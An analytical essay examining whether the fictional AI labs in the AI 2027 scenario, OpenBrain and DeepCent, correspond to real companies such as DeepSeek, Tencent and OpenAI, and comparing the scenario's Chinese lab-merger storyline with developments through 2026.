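At the start of 2026, a follow-up on the AI Futures Project's blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, narrowed OpenBrain's lead. As 2027 begins in the scenario, OpenBrain is only one month ahead of two other invented American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. That slight lead sets it apart from them. The change reflects how the real race looked when the follow-up was written, with several companies "jockeying for the lead". The LessWrong version opens with a chapter called "A Four-Way Race". The scenario came out of a research training program, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape it.

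Anthropic leads on some measures, and Alexander has come close to casting it as OpenBrain. In *Introducing Plan A*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, he credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", an Anthropic model. He was presumably referring to June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare later described. The models were available again on 1 July.

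In *AI 2027*, the government tries to control OpenBrain. Alexander counts something that happened to Anthropic as a success for that story, though he doesn't write that Anthropic is OpenBrain. This makes sense if OpenBrain can stand for any leading lab, but would be odd if it were a portrait of OpenAI.

The post introduced the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence until that year. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors name real companies in the introduction, writing that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind seem to understand the dangers and are going ahead anyway. Alexander also names real companies in his summary, where "existing companies" train the AIs and he lists Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI among them. The authors criticize four companies together rather than singling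 one out, which is consistent with the reason they gave for inventing OpenBrain.

In *AI 2040*, however, they no longer expect whoever "wins the race" to have much of a lead.

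## Whether DeepCent is DeepSeek

Gyges, who took OpenBrain for OpenAI, also thought DeepCent was "clearly a reference to DeepSeek". But DeepCent is based much less on DeepSeek than OpenBrain is on OpenAI, whose numbers the authors used to work out most of OpenBrain's. From the middle of the story, DeepCent is hardly a company.

### What points to DeepSeek

The names DeepCent and DeepSeek differ in only three letters. Both have a capital letter in the middle, and their second halves start with the same sound. The timing also encouraged the comparison. DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, in January 2025 and became famous within days. *AI 2027* came out less than eleven weeks later, when DeepSeek was the Chinese AI company people were talking about most.

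In late January, Fortune (2025) described recent Chinese releases besides DeepSeek's, including a model from MiniMax, a startup backed by Tencent and Alibaba. MiniMax said its model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on some tests, but few people outside the industry would have read "DeepCent" and thought of MiniMax.

DeepCent's situation in mid-2026 also sounds like DeepSeek's. AI 2027 describes DeepCent as one of "a few standouts" that do very impressive work with limited computing power, which was DeepSeek's reputation in early 2025.

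The closest link is a footnote that compares DeepCent's six-month lag behind OpenBrain with DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI. The authors considered DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, competitive with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, which puts DeepSeek a month behind by release date.

They thought the true gap was wider, because a company may have an equally good model for some time before it releases one. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so it presumably had an earlier version about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. Adding those months to the one month between the releases brings the lag closer to the six months in the story.

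This reasoning allows for OpenAI's unreleased work but not for DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek must also have had something close to R1 before releasing it. OpenAI showed a preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek showed one in November, a little over two months later. That gap still supports the authors' view that one month was too short.

The footnote compares DeepSeek with OpenAI where the story compares DeepCent with OpenBrain. That would make sense if the invented companies represent the real ones, but anyone estimating China's lag in early 2025 would have needed a real model from each country, and R1 and o1 were the obvious choice. AI 2027 also cites DeepSeek's work on the American side of the story, giving R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as examples of the technique OpenBrain uses to filter artificial training data for Agent-2.

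### The other half of the name

When AI 2027 introduces DeepCent, it lists "DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba, and others" in a note as having strong AGI projects. The note is more specific than the disclaimer about OpenBrain, which names no American candidates. DeepSeek comes first in the list, but AI 2027 presents it as one of several companies that could have filled DeepCent's role.

The list may also explain the name, since "DeepCent" combines the first half of DeepSeek with the second half of Tencent, the next company on the list. No author seems to have confirmed this, but DeepSeek alone doesn't explain the "Cent". The similar guess that OpenBrain combines OpenAI and Google Brain makes this one slightly more plausible, and vice versa.

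DeepSeek and Tencent were also in the news together in February 2025, while the authors were finishing the scenario. Fortune (2025) reported that Tencent was testing DeepSeek's model inside the Chinese version of WeChat. Baidu was adding DeepSeek to its search engine, and the carmaker BYD to its cars. The Tencent news makes it more plausible that the name blends DeepSeek and Tencent, though it doesn't show how the authors chose it.

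### From company to national project

Until the middle of 2026, DeepCent could pass for DeepSeek. Then China's General Secretary, who has always been suspicious of software companies, commits fully to AI and begins to nationalize the country's AI research. At first the companies only exchange ideas while they finish their own projects. By the end of the year they are sharing their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and dividing up the work. Within about a year, all the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent. The state is building a huge datacentre for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing where the researchers will eventually live.

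By this point in the story, almost half of China's AI computing power is working for the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to the Tianwan site. AI 2027 puts China's total at the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100s, which gives the collective nearly 1.5 million, not far below Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Since DeepCent had been short of chips, most of this capacity presumably came from its former rivals. No existing Chinese company has such a large share of the country's AI computing power, and DeepSeek would have to absorb several larger companies to reach it.

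DeepCent isn't responsible for the theft of Agent-2 either, since the party's leaders order it. If DeepCent were meant to be DeepSeek, AI 2027 would be predicting what the Chinese state might do with the company more than accusing the company of anything.

Dean also treats China as a unit in the Compute Forecast. His table of who uses the world's AI chips lists the leading American labs separately but gives China a single entry, "China AGI development". That entry's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 2% or 3% at the end of 2024 (he gives both figures) to 12% in 2027. China's total share barely changes, at around 13%. The increase comes from China devoting 90% of that total to AGI as it moves "towards a single national AI effort".

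Dean also lists the companies that own the chips, and the Chinese ones are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. DeepSeek's absence from the list doesn't rule out that DeepCent is DeepSeek, because OpenAI is absent too. OpenAI rents its chips, mainly from Microsoft.

The table of users is better evidence. Dean had to choose a leading American lab but not a leading Chinese one, because his projection works the same whichever Chinese lab is ahead.

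### How Chinese writers handled the names

Many of the Chinese writers who covered the scenario in its first few days left DeepCent out, though they might have been expected to say which company it was. On 4 April 2025, the news platforms Sina Finance and The Paper carried an article whose timeline omitted China. It went from early 2026, when AI automates coding, to late 2026, when AI takes some jobs, skipping the chapter "China Wakes Up". It also left out the theft of Agent-2.

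Two days later, Liu Pangpang published a light-hearted post on Tencent's news site. Liu kept the line about China waking up and joked that it had surely woken ahead of schedule. The post did not mention OpenBrain or DeepCent, the story's Chinese company, which may be partly named after Tencent.

Liu Wei, who writes a personal blog about AGI, was bolder and covered both the race and the theft, with China thinly disguised as "East Big". But he wrote that DeepCent was founded in mid-2026. In the story, it already exists by then, and the state gathers other researchers around it. He probably wouldn't have made that mistake if he had thought DeepCent was DeepSeek, which was already famous.

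One Chinese summary of the two endings leaves "OpenBrain" and "DeepCent" in Latin letters and doesn't explain either name. This preserves the possible pun on Tencent, which would be lost in Chinese because Tencent's Chinese name is Tengxun.

Discussion was franker on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario drew about 155,000 views. A common complaint there was that the scenario had made China the villain, rather than anything about its treatment of DeepSeek. One user asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by that user's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of OpenAI.

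This is weak evidence about what the authors meant. Chinese writers have good reason to avoid politically sensitive subjects, and naming a real Chinese company as the recipient of a stolen American model would have been riskier than repeating an invented name. They may have recognized a real company and left it unnamed out of caution.

### Which Chinese lab leads in 2026

S.K. pointed out to Gyges that the leading Chinese AI company could turn out to be Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 model came out in July 2025, three months after AI 2027. That would hardly change the plot, because the state would still merge Moonshot's team with those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others. Gyges partly agreed, writing that DeepCent is "more fungible in practice" because it is described in so much less detail than OpenBrain, but still thought that somebody like Vance would take it for DeepSeek.

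Since then, no Chinese lab has become the clear leader. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu held a summit on frontier AI in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists keynote speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, but none from DeepSeek.

In August, WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's AI companies, counted five frontier-model developers "setting the pace". It gives ownership figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot, presumably two of the five.

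ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may have more computing power than any other Chinese company. At the end of September 2026, DIGITIMES reported that the company occupied about a fifth of China's data center capacity and was the country's largest customer for rented computing power. So DeepSeek is one of several companies that could correspond to DeepCent, much as AI 2027 says in its footnote.

### Whether the merger has begun

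There is no sign yet of a merger like the one in the story. In December 2025, according to The Information's *Deepseek* coverage, Tencent was poaching researchers from ByteDance, which suggests the two were still separate companies competing for staff.

The Chinese labs share much of their work, but they do so publicly, where American labs can read it too. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reported that most of the popular papers on its platform, where developers share models and research, came from Chinese organizations, chiefly ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team. In the story, the Chinese companies pool their secrets to catch up with OpenBrain, so publishing them would defeat the purpose.

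In April 2026, The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest in DeepSeek, which was raising money for the first time. By August, WireScreen had found that Tencent had invested in all five leading developers, directly or through other entities. If DeepSeek is one of the five, Tencent now owns part of it, which would be a coincidence if "DeepCent" is a blend of the two companies' names.

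But owning part of a company is very different from merging with it. DeepSeek's founder still holds 81.6% of its Chinese operating company. The state also has some stakes, such as the 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company that WireScreen traced to government bodies, but that is far from nationalization.

China's official policy also seems to have other priorities. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the panellists broadly agreed that China does not treat AI as a race to AGI. They said its national plan aimed to get AI into use across manufacturing, healthcare, finance and consumer products, with ambitious targets for 2027 and 2030.

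A secret program would not come up at Davos, where one would expect to hear the reassuring version, but it would be harder to hide where the chips were going. In the story, more than 90% of China's new AI chips go to the national project by the end of 2026, which would leave ByteDance and everyone else very little room to expand.

Traders in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money prediction market, did not expect nationalization this soon either, at one point giving it a 9% chance.

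It may be too early to call the prediction wrong. At the pace of progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured in their July update, the events that the scenario sets in mid-2026 would happen around the end of the year. The delay could be longer, since the General Secretary's decision depends on politics as well as on the quality of the models. If China merges its labs, ByteDance, which has a fifth of the country's data center capacity, would be at least as natural a base for the merged lab as DeepSeek.
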